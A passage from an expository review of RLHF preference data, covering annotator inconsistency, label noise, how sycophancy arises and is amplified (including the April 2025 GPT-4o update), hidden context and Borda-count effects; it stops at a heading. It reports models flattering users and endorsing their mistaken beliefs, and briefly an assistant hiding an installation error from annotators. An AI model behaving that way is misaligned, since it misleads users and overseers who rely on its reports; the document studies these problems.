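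Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small labelling projects. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. But in their detailed results, the label changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and for 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two figures.

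A randomly chosen half might also have changed some labels, but the simulation did not include one for comparison. Changes were especially likely in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose 64% of the requests from the middle of their harm scale, where a few points can reverse a majority. Filtering would probably change fewer labels in ordinary data with more clear cases.

Filtering would also make the labels stricter, and a model trained on them might refuse more borderline requests. The data don't show that the stricter ratings are correct. On Coyne's authority view, a developer who removed these annotators would exclude lenient people from a vote on what AI should do.

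### Screening and diverse recruitment

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether the inconsistency ratio of 97 PluriHarms annotators could be predicted from their ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, internet habits and psychological traits. None of these was a statistically significant predictor, so the study gives developers little reason to expect that recruiting certain kinds of people would avoid inconsistent annotators. After the model allowed for these traits, differences between people accounted for about 11% of the remaining variation, and differences between themes for about 51%. The same person could look consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another.

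Annotators' traits slightly predicted how harmful they considered the requests. Li and colleagues found higher ratings among people who used social media more or had more experience of online toxicity, and lower ratings among men, liberals and people with more education. These and other traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%.

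Recruiting a more diverse group could therefore change how strict the average rating is, but there is little reason to expect it to make individuals more consistent. If some members of a small group have no settled opinion, a developer could mistake their random responses for the group's distinctive values. Having the same people rate the same answers again would help to tell the two apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings would spend another $250 on 500 repeats. A more thorough check would add reworded versions of 10–15% of the items. For important datasets, they suggest repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks and interviewing 10–20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. They also suggest letting annotators answer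 "unsure", and asking only whether a greeting is acceptable instead of asking for a score out of 100.

The cheapest version would identify only the most clearly inconsistent annotators. The researchers say a developer needs at least 15–20 repeats per annotator. If annotators see 20 repeats and must match their earlier choice on at least 16 to pass, about 4% of those who normally match 90% of the time would fail by chance, and 24% of those who normally match only 70% of the time would pass.

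### Two objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings persist among people who passed attention checks and rated obvious cases sensibly, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. They are responding to the objection that the inconsistencies come from inattention, which clearer tasks and better quality control could fix. Their response reasonably answers the claim that a few careless annotators caused the problem. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks, and the remaining annotators gave clearly harmless requests an average of 6.6.

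The reply does not rule out occasional lapses, because three checks among more than 150 items can't show that someone read every request carefully. Each check also stated the range in which to answer. The person who rated the reactor requests 100 and 0 may have constructed two different opinions or misread the second request. A repeat test could help distinguish these explanations, because a misreading should rarely happen twice.

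Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency. For example, a developer can add a figure for each annotator's reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment. Giving less weight to an unreliable score doesn't fix a confusing question, so developers have good reason to find out why scores vary.

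They also argue that noise models work poorly because inconsistent annotators are more lenient. This argument is weaker, because a model can include a term for each annotator's strictness, much as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi added one for a known preference.

### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Annotators may also fail to notice when their choice has been switched. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between two AI answers at a time and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

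This suggests that a written explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference, but it doesn't show that people would choose differently if they saw the pair again. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other, and some may have trusted the page over their memory. Some explanations still matched the original choice, which suggests that those participants remembered it but didn't object.

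Wu also tested how much incorrect labels affect reward models by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's data at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank faster. It halved with 16% of labels reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could miss the narrower gap.

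Errors on close pairs did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the answers' scores were closest, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels came from the clearest pairs. This exaggerates the effect of wavering annotators, because Wu reversed all of the close pairs and they would reverse about half at most. Still, the result suggests that repeat tests would be most useful on close pairs.

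No one has tested whether removing inconsistent responses produces a better reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues call an open question. To answer it, a developer would need to train reward models on filtered and unfiltered data and have people judge the answers each one scores highest. The reward models' own scores would not be enough. In Wu's experiment, reversing half the labels removed all information about quality. The reward model's highest-scoring answer out of 64 was then no better than a random pick, yet the top score kept rising as the number of answers grew.

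## Sycophancy as a bias found after the data were collected

Researchers found sycophancy because they already suspected it; repeat tests would not have exposed it. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human approval could produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models echoed users' stated political and philosophical views. Anthropic released its preference data the same year, but it was still unclear whether the annotators' choices helped cause sycophancy.

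### Agreement as a feature of the chosen answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first showed that the behaviour was widespread. Five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

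The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They used Claude 2 to brainstorm features that might matter, and had GPT-4 judge which answer in each pair showed more of each one. The 23 features included being truthful, being funny, and agreeing with beliefs that the user had stated or implied. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices when the others were equal:

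P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they show it equally, and each α is that feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Annotators also favored truthful answers, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

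Sharma and colleagues also checked whether an unrecorded factor could have produced the result. They left one feature at a time out of the regression and looked at how far the other estimates moved. The result held, but this test only covers missing factors that behave like the recorded ones.

### Persuasive errors

To see what happens when agreeing with a user means endorsing a falsehood, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a short correction, and a longer correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the short correction 95% of the time. The longer correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher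 45% of the time.

These figures are close to a worst case. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. The short corrections were also at a disadvantage if the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. And the hardest group, which contained the claims Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, included matters of opinion, such as whether the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing".

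Five annotators also compared each sycophantic answer with the longer correction, without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These annotators had not written the prompts, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter them. Those who preferred the sycophantic answer may have shared the misconception or been unable to tell which of two convincing answers was right.

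### Confident wording and missed mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Annotators marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

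| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to annotators | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | Annotators' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two answers. But the gap between the errors the researchers found and those the annotators reported is much too large for the small sample to explain.

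The annotators worked under fairly good conditions. They had a written definition of each type of error and instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Their median pay was above £13 an hour, and the form included attention checks. They did not receive extensive training. Hosking and colleagues think such training might help, along with more precise instructions and more examples.

The definitions did affect what annotators valued. Annotators who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors than did the scores of annotators who rated only overall quality. A checklist can therefore make annotators give more weight to accuracy, even if they still miss mistakes that are stated confidently.

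### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, sycophancy was a well-known problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But on 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It gives no figures for the effect of each change and calls this explanation an early assessment.

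Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover personality as well as skills such as maths and coding, generally looked good. The small number of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, but the evaluations it used to approve releases did not test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

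The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. If people press thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Project Lily's instructions to look for sycophancy came later.

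### Why a varied body of users did not cancel the bias

OpenAI said that ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, "across every culture and context". Few annotation projects could recruit such a varied group. But users with opposite opinions can all prefer answers that match their own views.

Suppose half of users believe a claim and half reject it, and that users approve of 60% of answers that agree with them and 40% of those that don't.

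| Answer | Approval from believers | Approval from those who reject the claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| The claim is false | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Whatever the user already thinks | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The two groups' preferences cancel out on whether the claim is true, so the feedback looks balanced on the issue, but both groups favor answers that agree with the user. A reward model that sees the user's message can learn this pattern, and adding more users from either side only provides more evidence for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point about preference data that covers both sides of an issue.

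They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. When a prompt contains a mistake, its writer often believes it and may choose an answer that repeats it, even if they don't enjoy flattery. Thumbs-up data and the ratings in PRISM always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Nobody has tested the conjecture, but it suggests that letting a diverse group judge answers to their own questions could strengthen the bias.

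### When training amplifies a small lean

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts containing a false belief, and divide a model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, then at the theoretical optimum:

change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

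Here M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, where r is the reward model's score and β is the penalty strength used in the earlier examples. M₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If the model sometimes gives each kind of answer, p(1 − p) and Z are positive, so agreement increases if and only if M₁ is larger than M₀. Sycophancy therefore grows when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with the highest scores.

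If β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, it is enough to compare ordinary average scores. Sycophancy then grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference back to the annotators through pairs that contain one answer of each kind:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in a pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices correctly, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when B is positive. If the formula is only roughly correct, B has to exceed a margin that depends on its errors.

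For example, a lean of 56 to 44 towards agreement, the largest effect any single feature had in Anthropic's data, puts agreeing answers 0.24 points ahead of correcting ones in the reward model. The table shows the result at β = 0.1, assuming that every agreeing answer has this same lead over every correcting one.

| Agreeing answers before training | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
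| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 92% |

The same bias toward agreement does much less harm to a model that already corrects the user almost every time, because the model produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win can be a misleading guide to how training will change sycophancy. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering and annotators choose them 60% of the time, while the tenth is so dangerous that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, but B is slightly negative because the dangerous answers lose so heavily. Very light training would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic. At β = 0.1, however, training would nearly eliminate the dangerous answers and strongly favour the mildly flattering ones, so sycophancy would rise.

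To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set led to more sycophancy, while on the others it led to less. This confirms the predicted direction, but the result partly follows from the method, because reward scores determined both how the prompts were grouped and which answers were picked.

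They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. To apply such a penalty, a developer must be able to reliably detect agreement with a false belief, so someone must already have identified sycophancy.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Most sycophancy may not come from preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three measures of sycophancy to test three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

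This is good evidence against blaming annotators for all of a model's sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that the model behind Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning. But the example answers used in fine-tuning can come from existing models, as they do at OpenAI, so some may carry over a bias from those models' preference training. The result is also weak evidence about GPT-4o, because OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' approval.

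Preference training can also remove a fault that a model already has. If annotators had strongly preferred corrections, reinforcement learning should have reduced sycophancy wherever it came from. Sharma and colleagues observed that some forms increased instead.

### Searching for features that nobody suspected

Sharma's team had to put agreement on their list before they could measure it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search preference data without such a list. The method converts both answers in a pair into numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one set from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which apply to any pair.

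A language model then proposes a description of a feature, such as "uses emojis", from five pairs in which the feature is prominent. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if that model's judgements do not match the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the annotators' choices among answers of similar length.

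The researchers searched seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 |
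| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Many of the refusals in the LMArena data were appropriate responses to toxic requests, but visitors had voted for unsafe answers instead. Reversing up to 1,000 of these labels raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. Random choice would have scored 25%.

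The sustainability result shows why someone still has to read the examples. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

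Another method is to look for features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe these features, then classifies them as positive or negative by whether they align with human preferences. The positive ones include careful calculation and concern for privacy. But if annotators share a preference for flattery, a flattery feature would also count as positive, so a person has to decide which of the preferred features are desirable.

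### What a search of the text can miss

The features that Movva and colleagues found account for about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so the model may also be using others that they did not find.

Sycophancy is hard to find this way because it depends on how an answer relates to the user's message, and the search compares only the answers. It could detect an opening such as "You're right", but an answer that repeats a user's mistake in neutral language looks like any other statement. Including the prompts did not improve predictions, perhaps because answers usually reveal what the user asked. Even so, the features highlighted for Anthropic's data do not include agreement with the user, which Sharma's team had found to be one of the strongest influences there.

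The search also leaves out factual accuracy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representation of text is unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. The search could therefore find that annotators like a confident tone, but not that the tone makes them overlook errors.

Some influences on annotators can't be detected in the text. The researchers randomly swapped the order of each pair, which prevents a habit of choosing the first answer from distorting the results but also makes the habit impossible to find. Public datasets also usually lack records of annotators' working conditions, so researchers might find that comforting answers win unusually often but could not connect this to the strain described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

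### Which remedies could have caught sycophancy

Written definitions came closest to catching sycophancy in advance. A general rule about truth, such as OpenAI's 2022 instruction to correct false premises, can rule out many sycophantic answers even if its writers have never heard of sycophancy. But such a rule does not cover excessive praise for a poem or encouragement to make a rash decision. By 2025, OpenAI had a written principle that covered both, but users were not applying it when they gave responses a thumbs-up.

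Training could have helped annotators check facts and distrust a confident tone, but it could not have taught them to recognise flattery as a separate problem until someone had described it. Higher pay would mainly have helped them catch factual mistakes, though Hosking's annotators were reasonably paid and still missed most of these.

Recruiting more varied annotators would have done little to reduce sycophancy, but changing which annotators judge which prompts might have helped more. If people are more likely to prefer sycophantic answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as conjectured, a developer could reduce sycophancy by having someone else judge the answers, even without knowing about the problem. Some sycophancy would remain, since Sharma's annotators had not written the prompts and still sometimes chose the sycophantic answer.

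OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before the release but could not name it. A company can't cancel every update that feels slightly off, but it could ask testers to save the conversations that bothered them, and then look for what those conversations have in common before deciding whether to release the model.

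## Why preference labels cannot reveal every cause behind them

Sycophancy is a bias only if people do not really want a chatbot to agree with them, and we cannot tell from preference labels alone whether they do. Suppose a user says that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, asks for a comment, and gets two answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake.

In one possible world, people value agreement, so they consider the agreeing answer better by 0.405 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. In another, people value only accuracy, which puts the correction ahead by one point, but agreement sways their choices by 1.405 points in the other direction. If we write the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) as a sum, then

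log-odds of A over B = [value of A − value of B] + [sway of A − sway of B]

| | People value agreement | People value accuracy, but agreement sways them |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the agreeing answer in value | +0.405 | −1 |
| Lead of the agreeing answer in sway | 0 | +1.405 |
| Log-odds of choosing it | +0.405 | +0.405 |
| How often people choose it | 60% | 60% |

A reward model learns the same 0.405-point lead for the agreeing answer in both worlds. After training on this reward with the β of 0.1 used in earlier examples, a model that had given the two answers equally often would agree with the user 98% of the time. This suits people who value agreement, but if people value accuracy, the right reward would have made the model correct the mistake almost every time. More labels would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

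### Any values can explain any choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It models a person as a reward function, which describes what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any set of values.

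Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that absurd explanations can be very short. For example, a person might have no preferences and just happen to act this way, or might want only to act in exactly this way. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length. An annotator who usually picks accurate answers may want accuracy and be fairly good at choosing it, or may want inaccuracy and be equally bad at choosing it.

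The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation. No developer knows this much, so more data would not overturn the proof. However, it also assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are intricate and people disagree about what is rational. This argument is less convincing, since human behaviour is intricate too, and a person's real values and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the mirror image of that explanation would be about as short, so simplicity alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

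They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation cannot supply. They hope a few minimal ones will be enough. For instance, assuming that people usually choose better than chance rules out the mirror image. But this assumption does not distinguish the two goldfish worlds, because people who value accuracy could choose well on most questions and still be swayed on this one.

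### What modest assumptions can add

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a computer could learn people's biases from data with some help. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence moving around a grid towards rewards. In one version, the computer assumed that people were close to optimal. In another, the researchers gave it the simulated people's goals on some tasks, and it learned from their behaviour how they planned, then used this to infer their goals on new tasks.

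Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network used to learn it planned poorly, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

Golden questions could serve as the tasks with known goals. If a developer found that agreement swayed annotators by 1.405 points on misconceptions with verified answers, it could subtract that amount on questions without verified answers. This works only if the effect is similar on those questions, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases on different tasks. The developer must also have decided that only accuracy counts on the golden questions.

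An imperfect model of human behaviour can still be useful for inferring people's values from their actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference in contrived cases. But under a condition that excludes such cases, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the error in the model, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the values.

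This is encouraging for developers who already have a good model of people, but developers cannot use it to check whether their model is good. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true values if the model were correct, and they measure the model's error using those true values. In the goldfish example, a developer who ignores sway would expect people who value accuracy to choose the agreeing answer 27% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time. The developer can calculate this large error only by knowing what people value.

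Annotators may also lack information. If they see everything relevant and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every outcome, apart from a constant added to all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the comparisons may not determine these values when annotators see only part of what happened, even if the developer knows exactly what they believe about the rest.

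In a simplified version of one of their examples, an AI assistant is asked to install some software, and the log shows no errors. Either the assistant did nothing, or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error message. Suppose an annotator considers these equally likely and values the unseen outcome at −5 on average. The annotator might value doing nothing at 0 and a hidden failure at −10, or might value both at −5 and so consider a hidden failure no worse than doing nothing. If both outcomes always produce the same log, comparing logs will never show which values the annotator holds.

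### Hidden context and Borda count

So far we have assumed that all annotators have the same values. When their values differ, we also can't tell from the labels whose values they record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

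In one example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total, the labels favour leaving out the grant by 80 to 20, and training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

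The labels would be split 80:20 whether the grant mattered a little or enormously to the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use such comparisons to rank answers by their average value to people, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example in which 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. DPO ranks that answer higher, although its average value is lower.

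What ordinary preference learning does instead is rank answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

Borda count of an answer = average probability that annotators prefer it to another answer

The theorem assumes that every pair of answers appears equally often, that labels are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. In the case of the person who failed a driving test for the third time, suppose 60% of annotators want practical help and rank the practice plan first, the explanation second and the consolation last. The other 40% think it is too early for a plan, so they rank the explanation first, the consolation second and the plan last.

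| Answer | Preferred to the plan | Preferred to the explanation | Preferred to the consolation | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice plan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Consolation | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts the explanation about 0.31 points ahead of the plan, although most annotators prefer the plan. At β = 0.1, a model that gave all three answers equally often before training would give the explanation about 95% of the time afterward. If the developer had never offered the consolation, the plan would have led by 0.41 points and the trained model would have given it 98% of the time. The result therefore depends on the consolation, even though it is nobody's first choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a similar reversal.

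The explanation may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. But developers who fit a reward model usually think they are measuring quality rather than choosing a voting rule.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who wants the plan chose the consolation over the explanation, the explanation's count would fall to 40%, the consolation's would rise to 50%, and the plan would win with 60%. To do this deliberately, annotators would have to know roughly what others prefer, but the resulting labels would look like sincere ones.

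Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, ranking the answers by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average value, under fairly mild conditions.

### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so an answer that half of annotators love and half hate should get a high variance. They then calculate

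r² = variance of mean scores across answers / (variance of mean scores across answers + average variance within an answer)

An r² near 1 means that the answers account for most of the variation in scores, and a lower value suggests more hidden context. A test of this measure used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and the reward model's input did not include which aim applied to each pair.

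| Training data | r², predicting a mean and variance | r², predicting probabilities for a fixed set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² fell when the researchers mixed the two aims. But a developer could not tell from r² alone that something was hidden, since it was 0.53 for the mixed data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other. To detect the drop, the developer would need a comparable dataset without the hidden context. The researchers had one because they already knew about the two aims.

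The range of scores can also help when nobody has found the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on safe answers paired with harmful ones that earlier researchers had obtained by tricking chatbots. An ordinary reward model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The version with a fixed set of scores preferred it 32% of the time when judged by its average score, but only 13% when judged by a score near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

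This works because the two aims shift the labels in different directions. If agreement affects every annotator equally, it creates no such spread, and r² is the same in both goldfish worlds.

Even where labels do conflict, the cause may be unclear. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish wavering, lasting differences of opinion and forced choices by people with no preference. An even split could come from any of these:

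| Annotators | Two people disagree | One person changes their choice on a repeat | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waver between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so they pick at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Showing the same annotator an item more than once distinguishes lasting differences from the other cases, and letting annotators abstain identifies those with no preference. This gives a formal reason for the repeats and the "unsure" option that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. The proof assumes that annotators do not remember their first choice, and Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

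### When annotators' aims go with their questions

Hidden context does more damage when it also affects what annotators judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this by treating a question and its two answers like a drug in a medical trial, with the annotator's choice as the outcome. A reward model has to predict what people would choose if they saw other questions and answers. In the researchers' framework, three assumptions make this possible:

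- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make when shown that question and those answers.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded influences both what annotators see and how they choose.
- Positivity: every combination of question and answers has some chance of appearing.

Nobody could collect every possible text, so the researchers require positivity only for combinations of the features that matter, such as topic, tone and completeness. They stress that unconfoundedness concerns "who scores the texts and not their contents".

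The experiment used a version of Anthropic's data in which every pair had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The original annotators had labelled each pair for only one of these aims, and Siththaranjan and colleagues had added a synthetic label for the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made six training sets of 30,000 examples, varying how often the aim matched the type of question. A 50% match meant the two were unrelated. At 100%, as in the original data, helpfulness labels came only with ordinary requests and harmlessness labels only with attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

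All the reward models used the aim behind each label. The ordinary model received it along with the text. A second design processed the text without the aim and had a separate output for each aim. In an adversarial version of the second design, training also discouraged the model from keeping information about the text that another network could use to guess the aim. The table gives accuracy on new examples, where random guessing would score 50%.

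| Training examples in which aim and question matched | Ordinary model, matched tests | Ordinary model, mismatched tests | Separate outputs, mismatched tests | Adversarial version, mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

As aims and questions became more closely linked, the ordinary model did worse on mismatched tests but better on matched ones. A developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would have seen accuracy rise as the confounding got worse.

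The adversarial design helped considerably when the training data included some mismatched examples. With 20% mismatched examples, it beat an ordinary model trained with 50%. With none, it did slightly worse than the ordinary model, and no design scored above 55%. A better architecture can make good use of a few informative examples but cannot replace them. These designs also need a record of each annotator's aim, which a developer would not have for an unidentified confounder.

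Features of the answers can also be correlated. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three-quarters, then trained reward models on only the texts and labels. When they raised the correlation between the two features from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation across the whole dataset they drew on was 0.63, so the problem is not confined to extreme cases.

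For these reasons, they want developers to control what annotators see instead of relying on new architectures. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes an architecture that separates features that affect the true reward from features that do not, such as length. But agreement affects the true reward in only one of the two goldfish worlds, and both produce identical labels, so such a model cannot learn from the labels which group agreement belongs in.

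### What random assignment fixes

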